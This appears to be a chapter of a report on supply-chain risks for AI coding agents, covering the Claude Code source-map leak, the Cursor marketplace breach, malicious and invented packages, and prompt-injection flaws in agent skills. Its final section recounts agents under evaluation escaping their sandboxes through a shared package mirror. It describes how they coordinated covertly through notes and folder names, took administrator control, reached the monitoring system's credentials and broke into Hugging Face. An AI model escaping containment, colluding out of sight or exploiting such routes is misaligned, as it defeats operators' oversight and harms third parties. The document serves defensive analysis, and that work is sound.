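After a sound build, the publisher still has to choose which files go into the package, and the package has to reach the user through a registry or marketplace. The publisher may include something it meant to keep private, or someone may alter the package on the way. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) mentions a case of each kind of harm from March 31, 2026. Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that contained its private source code but no hostile code, and attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library.

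### A debugging file in the Claude Code package

Anthropic's developers write Claude Code in TypeScript, which a build tool turns into JavaScript before release. The JavaScript is compact and hard to read because such tools usually remove comments and shorten names. A source map is a file that matches positions in the JavaScript to positions in the source, so developers can trace a crash back to a line they wrote. Some source maps also contain the full text of the source.

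Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code's npm package included a source map containing the full source code. The 59.8-megabyte map held about 512,000 lines from roughly 1,900 files, including the addresses of internal databases. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it. The leak involved no break-in. Xie blames a missing or incomplete list of files to exclude from the package, along with a known bug in Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript, that produced source maps even in release builds. Anthropic said it had exposed the code by accident, according to Particle.news' *After Claude Code Leak, Malware Lures Surface as Researchers Flag Critical Flaw*.

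To catch the mistake, a person or a program had to search the finished package for files that didn't belong. Version control checks would have missed it because they examine the files that developers save to a repository. The source code was supposed to be in Anthropic's private repository, and the map didn't exist until the build created it. A signature or an independent rebuild wouldn't have helped either, because the map was a genuine product of Anthropic's build.

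A project can tell npm either which files to leave out of a package or which to include. Listing the files to include is safer if maintainers forget to update the list, because any new kind of file the build produces is left out by default. With a list of exclusions, npm publishes the new file until somebody adds it to the list.

Xie presents the leak as a result of "vibe coding", in which developers let an AI write code and accept it with little review. Claude Code's lead developer had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to the product. That makes Xie's explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish whether a person or an AI wrote the packaging rules, and people can also forget to exclude a file.

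### What the leak changed

Existing installations of Claude Code worked as before. The leak didn't let anyone publish a new version, and a source map doesn't run as a program. But the leak made the harness much easier to study, including how it compares commands with its permission rules. Attackers could already download the compact JavaScript and work through that, so the leak mainly saved them time in searching for a flaw, which is one of the attacker's costs in the earlier example.

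The security company Adversa AI disclosed such a flaw soon afterwards. According to Particle.news, Claude Code could skip its deny rules when a command had very many parts. Publishing the source code can't have created this bug, and secrecy had at most delayed its discovery by attackers and by researchers who would report it.

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An agent's vendor would be wise to apply the same rule to the harness. Cline's developers already have to, since anyone can read their code. Secrecy does delay attackers somewhat, especially when it hides the patterns in a rule filter, but a vendor can't make leaked code secret again the way it can replace a leaked password. At Anthropic's request, GitHub removed more than 8,000 copied repositories, then restored some unrelated ones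 after Anthropic narrowed the request.

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals had set up fake GitHub repositories that offered "leaked" copies of Claude Code and delivered credential-stealing malware, according to the security company Trend Micro. The victims were people who went looking for the leaked code, not people who had simply updated Claude Code.

### A check at the moment of publication

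Xie's VibeGuard inspects a project after the build and blocks publication if the findings violate its policy. Its five scanners look for source maps, faulty packaging settings, stray private files, passwords or keys in the code, and risky dependencies. The source-map scanner opens each map to check whether it contains the original code, since a map with only positions reveals far less. The default policy allows up to five medium-severity findings but no high or critical ones, and it always blocks a map that contains source code.

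Xie tested VibeGuard on eight artificial projects. One imitated the Claude Code leak, six had other planted problems, and one was clean. With five categories of problem in each project, there were 40 results to check:

| | Problem present | No problem present |
|---|---|---|
| VibeGuard reported a problem | 17 | 2 |
| VibeGuard reported nothing | 0 | 21 |

VibeGuard found every problem, and 17 of its 19 reports (89%) were correct. Xie's description of the projects lists only 16 planted problems, so one of the 17 may have been unplanned. Both false alarms came from the scanner for packaging settings. Under each of three policies, VibeGuard blocked all seven flawed projects and passed the clean one. It reported ten findings in the imitation of the Claude Code leak, two of them critical.

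These results show that the idea works on clear cases, but not how well it would work on a vendor's real product. Xie calls the perfect detection rate an upper bound. Even if the 17 problems were a random sample of real packaging mistakes, a tool that misses 16% of them would have about a 5% chance of catching all 17. The sample wasn't random, because Xie chose the categories, wrote the scanners and planted the problems. A single clean project also can't show how often VibeGuard would block a good release.

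Some correct decisions were also close. The most lenient policy tolerates three high-severity findings. Two flawed projects had four such findings and no critical ones, so they might have passed with one fewer. One of the two had a source map among its planted problems.

Xie suggests running the check when the AI assistant is about to publish, in the build pipeline, and as part of npm's publishing command. That would catch more mistakes, but an attacker could avoid all three checks by contacting npm directly, as in the TanStack attack. A publisher's checks also can't stop someone from altering the package later in distribution, as happened to Anthropic's extension in October.

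### From a supplier's key to Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. Its users can also add Claude Code as an extension, which they download from Cursor's own marketplace. On October 29, 2026, that marketplace delivered altered copies of the extension. Cursor traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for it and other customers. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, and Lazzaroni (2026), in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque*, describe the report that Cursor published on November 13. The attacker went through five steps:

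1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a cloud store where it shared data with the company. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
2. The key allowed the attacker to read the store but not change it. The store held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
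3. With those credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor used internally. The data there included archived source code, emails with customers and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
4. The data taken from Cursor's internal systems also included a credential that the attacker could use to change what the marketplace delivered.
5. The attacker used it to place altered copies of Anthropic's extension in the marketplace's cache, a store of copies ready for download.

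Read-only access prevented the attacker from changing anything in the shared store, as intended, but reading a credential can let someone make changes elsewhere. Cursor said the exposed API credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers. For a company with a million customers, that could still be nearly 100, and an attacker may need only one useful credential.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor's monitoring detected unusual activity partway through the attack, and the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. However, the attacker already held the marketplace credential, which still worked after the clean-up. The clean-ups at Cline and Grafana also left the attacker with one working credential.

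According to Cursor's report, the attacker changed only Cursor's cache, and Open VSX, a public extension registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, was unaffected. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* had first reported that the security company Phorion found the altered extension on Open VSX, but the article added the next day that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this. The confusion is understandable because Open VSX had been the default library behind Cursor's marketplace since June 2025.

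The altered copies used the extension's real name and Anthropic's real publisher name. Sharma observed that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real". Cursor's editor could have detected the change by checking each download against a checksum obtained directly from Anthropic or Open VSX. A checksum stored beside the file in Cursor's cache would have offered less protection, because an attacker who could replace the file might also have been able to replace the checksum.

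### Eleven hours and a faulty backdoor

The altered extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* said that at most 5,000 users were affected, meaning that they may have received the altered file. Cursor has not published how many ran it. The company first listed only version 2.1.313 as affected and later added 2.1.312.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so Claude Code's runtime controls had nothing to check. The code tried to let the attacker log in remotely through SSH. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted keys, and tried to switch SSH on and open a connection through which the attacker could enter. It also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of settings that looked likely to hold passwords or cloud keys.

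Most of these backdoors did not work because an extension usually lacks the administrator rights needed to switch SSH on, and the attacker had made mistakes in the code for that step. Cursor initially said that this step would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances". But Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, warned that the backdoor was ready to use on any Mac where remote login over SSH was already on, or where the user turned it on later.

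The operating system's administrator requirement was a real control outside the agent and the editor, but the coding mistakes were a matter of luck. An attacker who wanted the developer's keys could have written code to copy them immediately, without needing administrator rights.

Cursor removed the extension, closed the whole marketplace while it checked for other changes, and had the attacker's server taken offline, which cut off any working backdoors that depended on it. Uninstalling the extension left the attacker's key and start-up scripts in place, so affected users still had to remove those. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on November 1, three days after the altered extension appeared, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

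### The organisations behind one extension

Someone who installed Claude Code in Cursor depended on more organisations than the two whose names they could see:

| Organisation | What the user needed it to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release a sound extension | It did |
| Eclipse Foundation | Keep the copy on Open VSX intact | It did, by Cursor's account |
| Cursor | Deliver that copy unchanged and protect its own credentials | An attacker stole credentials and replaced files in the cache |
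| Fireworks AI | Keep Cursor's key secret | It exposed the key |
| Makers of Cursor's internal tools | Keep out people without authorisation | The attacker used valid credentials |

That makes four named organisations, plus an unknown number of toolmakers. Fireworks had suppliers too. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* describes two break-ins at Fireworks, one of which came through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. If that break-in exposed Cursor's key, the cloud provider was a fifth. (These break-ins belong to a wider run of attacks on companies that host AI systems, which a later section covers.)

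Each user's security also depended on strangers, because the attack relied on credentials left in other people's coding sessions. Turning on Privacy Mode kept a user's own sessions out of the shared store but would not have protected that user from the altered extension.

Microsoft confirmed that its own Visual Studio Marketplace had not distributed the malicious copies and that the attack had not affected the npm package. Two developers could therefore have installed what looked like the same version of Claude Code on the same morning, with only the one using Cursor's marketplace at risk.

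Cursor has since rebuilt its marketplace, moved its model traffic away from Fireworks and cut off Fireworks' access to shared data. This removes one organisation from the list, but its replacement could end up in the same position. Keeping credentials out of shared session records would protect users regardless of which company holds the key.

### Recommended extensions that nobody owned

An attacker can also mislead users without altering a legitimate file. In July 2025, SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reported that a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing an imitation of a popular programming extension that was listed on Open VSX. The imitation ranked fourth in the search results and the real extension eighth, probably because the imitation had been updated more recently. A careful user might still have noticed the wrong name.

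Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious extensions, found that attackers could have published extensions under the exact names that some code editors recommended. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae are built from the code of Microsoft's VS Code and inherited its list of recommended extensions. Microsoft's licence doesn't allow them to use its marketplace, so they use Open VSX instead. Some of the recommended extensions existed only on Microsoft's marketplace, so their names were unclaimed on Open VSX and anybody could have registered them.

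The editors would then have recommended that extension to the people likely to want it. Some recommendations appeared when a user opened a certain type of file, and others when the editor detected a certain program on the machine, such as the database PostgreSQL. The list had been safe in VS Code, where each name led to the intended extension, but became unsafe when other companies kept the names and looked them up in a different registry.

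Koi registered six of the names and uploaded empty extensions with no icon and a description saying they were placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them, over 500 of them choosing the one for PostgreSQL. These developers would have received malicious extensions if Koi had uploaded those instead. Koi attributes the installations to trust in the editor's recommendations, which is probably right for many of the developers, though some may have searched for the extension by name.

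Koi found no attacker using the inherited recommendations, but someone appears to have exploited a similar gap. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor had installed a malicious extension while importing their extensions from VS Code. The user had chosen the genuine extension in VS Code, but its name had been unclaimed on Open VSX until somebody published the malicious one under it.

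Koi reported the recommendations to Google, Cursor and Windsurf in late November 2025. Cursor fixed its editor by December 1. Google twice closed the report without planning a fix, then accepted it, removed 13 recommendations on December 26 and marked the problem as fixed on January 1, 2026. Windsurf never replied. The Eclipse Foundation worked with Koi to check the remaining names on Open VSX and remove unofficial contributors. This closed the gap at the registry for every editor that used those names, so Windsurf's users also gained some protection.

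## Packages, skills and tools that agents choose for themselves

The developers who installed Koi's placeholder extensions chose to do so themselves, but coding agents now make many such choices for their users. When a developer asks for a feature, the agent picks a library, adds it to the project's dependency list and installs it. The developer may have no chance to notice an odd name or an unfamiliar registry before the library is installed.

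An agent can choose a package that is vulnerable or one that is malicious. A vulnerable package has a flaw that its author left by accident, and it does harm only if an attacker exploits the flaw. A malicious package contains code written to do harm, which may run as soon as the agent installs it. Updating to the newest version usually fixes a vulnerability but can bring in malicious code, since a malicious release is often the newest one.

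### Versions recalled from memory

A model learns about packages from its training data, so the version it remembers may be long out of date. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks that each asked for a feature without mentioning any package, and ran each task three times. In runs where the agents used the expected package, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an out-of-date version 29% of the time, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time.

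Much of this came from GitHub Actions, which has no standard command for adding the current version of a component. Both agents wrote an old version from memory in every GitHub Actions run. Excluding those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. In Python and npm projects, neither agent declared an out-of-date version, largely because they used installation tools that look up the latest release.

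Sharma and colleagues also wrote a hook that checks each declared version against the registry. It blocks the edit if the version is out of date or the package doesn't exist, and the agent then tries again. This moved the agents to the latest release in 93% of the runs where Opus had first chosen an old version, and in 96% of DeepSeek's. But while LiteLLM's malicious October release was live, such a hook would probably have steered agents towards it. (A later section covers delays before adopting new releases.)

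An old version isn't necessarily vulnerable. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) looked for known vulnerabilities in 117,062 dependency changes. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. The agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people's changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. People may have made more of their changes specifically to fix vulnerabilities, so these totals don't prove that agents are worse at the same job.

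Agents also seem to add new packages rarely. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents. That count leaves out packages an agent installed while working but didn't include in its proposal, and a malicious install script can do harm the first time it runs.

### Following a project's setup instructions

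Agents often take packages from a project's own instructions rather than choosing them. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (July 2026), Bagmar and Saraf tested what happens when an attacker has changed those instructions. They asked agents to read a newly downloaded Python project, install its dependencies and check that it worked, with no hint about security. The twelve scenarios contained five kinds of trap: wrong package names, untrusted sources, vulnerable versions, altered configuration, and a misleading error message.

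Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of a harness with a model, using Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. An agent caught a trap only if it avoided or reported it before installing anything. Adding up their results for some of the scenarios gives:

| What was wrong | Caught by all nine pairings | Caught by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously misspelt package name | 268 of 270 (99%) | 30 of 30 |
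| Plausible respelling, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) | 30 of 30 |
| Untrusted registry on the local machine | 17 of 90 (19%) | 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry at an outside address | 30 of 90 (33%) | 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry named only inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 (28%) | 10 of 10 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 |
| Package suggested by an error message | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |

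Agents were much better at spotting bad names than bad sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that this reflects the training data, since security warnings repeat misspelt names, while companies routinely use extra registries for legitimate reasons. Sources are also harder to judge because a misspelling is visible in the name, while a registry's legitimacy depends on facts about the company that the agent may not have. Opus avoided this problem by inspecting the package. Before refusing the local registry, it downloaded the package without installing it and found code that collected secrets.

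The same model could succeed in one harness and fail in another. On the same project, Opus caught the local registry in all 10 runs with Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught the outside registry in none of 10 runs with Claude Code but in all 10 with Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause before each command for the Opus result, and security instructions in Copilot's system prompt for the Sonnet result. The comparison shows that the harness made the difference, but it can't show which feature was responsible because the two programs differ in many ways.

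Agents also failed to use knowledge they had. No pairing refused a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. But when Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it refused one such version in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package every time, then identified it every time the user asked for a quick security review, but by then the package's code had already run. A late warning is more useful for an accidental vulnerability, which does nothing until someone exploits it. Opus gave such a warning in 28 of its 30 runs with Claude Code.

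The weakness with sources also appeared outside Python. Bagmar and Saraf repeated some scenarios with npm and with Cargo, Rust's package manager, using Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5. Only Opus refused an untrusted registry before installing from it, and it did so only on npm, when the registry had an outside address. Results for misspelt package names were mixed. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed a misspelt npm package without comment, and avoided the misspelt Cargo package only because it didn't exist, so the build failed.

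Bagmar and Saraf made up for some of these gaps with a fixed check, a hook that examines names, sources and versions before installation. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios it targeted. It found the vulnerable versions that every agent had missed, but not the package suggested by an error message, which every agent had caught. This fits Yang's finding that rules and judge models tend to miss different things. But Bagmar and Saraf built the hook specifically for these scenarios, and it covers only one way of installing Python packages.

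The judge in the running example makes an exception for packages on the project's dependency list, but in several of these scenarios the attacker wrote that list.

Bagmar and Saraf didn't give people the same tasks, so they can't say how much protection a person's pause before installing would have provided. That pause was probably a weak safeguard. They cite an earlier experiment, run long before coding agents were common, in which packages with misspelt names drew 45,334 installations in two weeks. In *npx Confusion*, a post for the security company Aikido, Eriksen recalls following a real project's documentation to a package that didn't exist. Eriksen would have approved the installation without checking if an attacker had registered the name, and says everyone does the same.

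### Accidental flaws in 48,682 skills

An agent that loads a skill takes on the skill's code, its dependencies and its written instructions. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) covers all 48,682 skills listed in March 2026 on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. The study excluded malicious skills and looked only for flaws that skill developers had left by accident. It assumes an attacker who uses only prompt injection and wants to run commands on the user's machine.

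Automated tools flagged suspicious skills, and the researchers then reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand:

| Accidental flaw | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a version with a known vulnerability | 1,555 | 3.2% |
| The agent's input can reach that vulnerability | 47 | 0.1% |
| The skill's own code can turn the agent's input into commands | 315 | 0.6% |
| Prints a password or key where the model will read it | 22 | 0.05% |

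The researchers could determine dependency versions for only 3,128 skills, and 49.6% of those depend on a vulnerable version of a package. Most skills declare no dependencies. Only 3% of the 1,555 affected skills let the agent's input reach the vulnerable function. The rest typically list a package they never use, or use a different part of it.

Still, the vulnerable dependencies reveal poor maintenance. For 78% of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Much of this came from five authors who copied everything installed in their own Python environments into published dependency lists. These lists contained 86% of the vulnerable Python dependencies that were pinned to an exact version. Six months later, authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases, although more than half of the affected skills had received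 some update.

#### Testing whether an attacker could reach the flaws

Li, Guo and colleagues ran two tests to find out which flaws mattered in practice. In the first, they tested 40 flagged cases in a sandbox by feeding hostile input straight to each skill. The attacks worked on 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code but on none of 14 vulnerable dependencies. A skill's script receives the agent's input directly, whereas a library flaw matters only if the skill passes that input to the vulnerable function.

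In the second test, the researchers checked whether hostile text would reach the skill. A live agent read content containing a hidden but harmless test command, then used one of 200 flagged skills. The command ran for 97 of the skills (48.5%), but in 95 of those cases the agent had copied the hostile text into its own command line, and the shell ran it before the skill started. The manual review had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills. When the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that passes arguments as plain text, the command ran for only 10 of the 200 skills (5%).

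Most of the danger in that test therefore came from how the harness started programs, and would have remained even if every skill had been fixed. The 48.5% may not apply to current agents, because the test used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. GPT-4o, a stronger model, refused values that were obviously code, but the researchers warn that it can't reliably block hostile text that looks like an ordinary argument.

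#### Flaws that ordinary packages don't have

That shell problem is one of three risks in the study that come from the agent itself. Another is that the model may carry out installation commands it finds in a skill's written instructions. Harnesses don't automatically run a skill's install script, but the model reads the instructions every time it uses the skill. The researchers estimate that about 910 skills have risky installation commands in their instructions, such as downloading a program and running it unchecked, compared with about 40 in install scripts, so a scanner that examined only install scripts would miss most of them.

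The third risk is that a skill prints a credential, such as a password. The agent's harness copies the skill's output into the model's context, where a later hostile instruction could try to extract the credential. In ordinary software, a printed password may go no further than the screen. Printed credentials were rare on ClawHub, with 22 confirmed cases and perhaps 125 more that the main search missed.

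### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register a package under one of them and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of invented package names. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented names. Commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended and open models 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall figure as 19.7%, so it mostly reflects the open models. Many of the mistakes were predictable. When the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, 43% of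 the names came back every time (IT Brew, 2025).

Those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented an average of 25% of the Python packages they mentioned, and letting them look up real packages reduced the rate to 11.5%.

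These rates depend on what is counted as an invented package. Churilov's figures fell by about a fifth after a check against the live registries, mainly because some names counted as invented were correct code. In Python, the name used to load a library can differ from the name of its package. The average for the eight small models would have been 32% if the researchers had counted parts of Python's standard library as invented packages.

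All five models that Churilov tested invented 104 of the same package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, though registry rules block some of the names. Attackers don't yet seem to do this much. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers also register names to protect them. Models also still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, though the registries had since removed it.

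Churilov tested single answers, whereas an agent has a chance to correct itself. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and it can look for the right one. If an attacker has registered the name, the agent gets no such error, and a check that the package exists also passes. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

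There is little evidence on how often agents make this mistake. In one project that used a well-known library without naming its package, Bagmar and Saraf found that all seven models worked out the correct name every time. Models have more trouble naming less familiar resources. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models also invent code repository addresses, in up to 85% of requests, and skill names, in up to 100%.

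#### The case of react-codeshift

An invented package name can also spread through skills, and an agent may then repeat a mistake another model made months earlier. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, react-codeshift, to a single update on October 17, 2025, that added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills included instructions to run react-codeshift, a plausible blend of the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the repository, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories.

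Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on January 14 and published an empty package. Automated mirrors and scanners download almost any new package, so the roughly 74 downloads on the first day meant little. Downloads usually stop after that, but this package had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show whether they came from agents, people or late scanners.

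The case was also smaller than the number of repositories suggests. All 237 contained the same mistake, mostly because they were direct copies of the original repository, and none was a major project. No one carried out an attack, but the case shows that an attacker could have received a small, steady number of installations by registering one unclaimed name, without needing a model to invent it again.

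### PromptMink

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers built packages to attract users. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report for the security company ReversingLabs, attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attackers published two layers of packages. The upper layer offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but its many ordinary dependencies were listed alongside a package from the lower layer that stole secrets.

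This arrangement let the attackers replace the malicious part while the bait kept its reputation. When npm removed one malicious package on October 7, 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. Later versions also gave them remote access to some machines and copied whole projects.

On February 28, 2026, a code change co-authored by Claude Opus added one of the bait packages, and the malicious package with it, to an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. One agent thus helped choose the dependency, and another ran it with access to its users' wallets. Pezo says the stolen credentials gave the attackers access to users' funds, but doesn't report that they took any.

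The co-author label shows that the model took part in the change, but not whether the model found the package itself or a person asked for it, or whether anyone reviewed the choice. Pezo found one other apparent user of the bait, a bot that described in January how the package had helped it create a cryptocurrency.

Pezo suggests that AI agents may have been the campaign's real targets, because the packages had long, persuasive documentation. That could be right, but attackers also write persuasive documentation for people. Two cases are weak evidence for Pezo's stronger claim, that the packages were better at fooling agents than at fooling people. ReversingLabs sells software security products and recommends its own tools for agents as a remedy, so it has an interest in the claim.

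Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions in the campaign over seven months, which measures the attackers' effort but not how many people they harmed. Industry-wide totals of malicious packages are also hard to interpret because they include some from researchers testing companies' defences. OpenSourceMalware reports that such researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

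An agent that checked only the package it chose would have struggled to avoid PromptMink. The bait was a real npm package with a sensible name and no malicious code of its own. OSV's entry for the bait, *MAL-2026-5495* (2026), dates from June 10, more than three months after the code change. But ReversingLabs had been detecting the malicious package it depended on since October 2025, so checking everything the bait would install against that company's data could have caught the attack.

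## Supporting services that every sandbox shares

An agent in a sandbox still has to download packages. An operator who doesn't want to give it an internet connection can provide a package mirror, a server on the operator's own network that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. The sandboxes download from the mirror, so only the mirror connects to the internet.

Agents share other services for similar reasons. Caches save them from repeating slow work, credential stores supply keys, and hosting platforms run the finished applications. Inference providers, which run models for other companies, and model gateways such as LiteLLM are also shared. The security company Wiz found that flaws in LiteLLM could let an attacker move from the gateway into a company's wider cloud systems. Nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways on the public internet still accepted the default key, according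 to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026).

One shared service is cheaper than many separate ones and easier to update, but if it fails, it fails for every sandbox that uses it. The beta factor counts this kind of common-cause failure. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in separate sandboxes, and each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to take over the mirror it uses. If every sandbox had its own mirror, one agent on average would find a way out. If they all share one mirror, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent takes it over, which could open a way out for all 1,000. If a takeover does open every sandbox, the expected number of open sandboxes rises from 1 to 632.

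### The package mirror in OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the escape to a package mirror.

ExploitGym measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents got packages through OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, JFrog's mirror program. OpenAI permitted the connection to Artifactory, and many workloads used the same credential for it.

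That credential also let agents store files. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note in the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. Agents in runs that were supposed to be separate were now exchanging messages through the mirror, and they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do it.

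By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly using information from the message board. A month later, they used another flaw to become administrators of the mirror. OpenAI then rebuilt it, but from July 8 agents got out through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They found credentials that its users had accidentally published, including 14 in a single public dataset, and shared them on the message board. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed.

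Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

### Boundaries that failed through the mirror

OpenAI had several boundaries around these agents, and the mirror gave them a way past most of them:

| Boundary | Intended separation | How agents used the mirror to get past it |
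|---|---|---|
| Network block | Sandboxes from the internet | They made the mirror contact outside servers for them |
| Separate containers | Each run from the others | They left messages, tools and stolen credentials in the mirror |
| Access levels | Ordinary users of the mirror from its administrators | They exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's |
| Fresh container for each run | New runs from old ones | A run on July 19 found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror, and became an administrator with it |
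| Trusted container images (ready-to-run copies of programs) | Approved images from altered ones | They replaced an approved image in the mirror's cache, though OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it |
| Container around the mirror | The mirror from OpenAI's other systems | They broke out to the machine beneath it and moved into connected cloud systems |

The agents' own sandboxes failed too. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead. Other agents had already reached the internet through the mirror the day before, so stronger containers would not have kept them all offline.

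The attacks on OpenAI's own systems show how much an attacker can reach through a package mirror, though they played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. These included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, so the agents had reached part of the system meant to detect them.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

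| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept their access to the mirror |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | The mirror had broken down under the agents' activity, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control | OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuild |
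| July 7 | None reported | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw | OpenAI didn't detect it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent system | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool reported unusual account activity linked to the mirror | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

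On June 27, the responders already knew that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They didn't stop the evaluation then, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Network scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability. On July 5, the responders treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, and incident response leaders hadn't yet recognised the importance of the agents' communication. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

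Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI connected the two cases on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

Siddik (2026) argues in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that the environment used to test an agent is part of the security boundary. Before a run, operators should therefore list and test every way out of that environment and decide who can pause the run. In OpenAI's case, the list would have had to include the mirror, even though it had a legitimate purpose.

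### Why fixing one flaw left the route open

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the mirror and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. This closed the known path to administrator rights. But sandboxes could still contact the mirror, the mirror could still contact the internet, and one run could leave information on it for another. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror started. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names.

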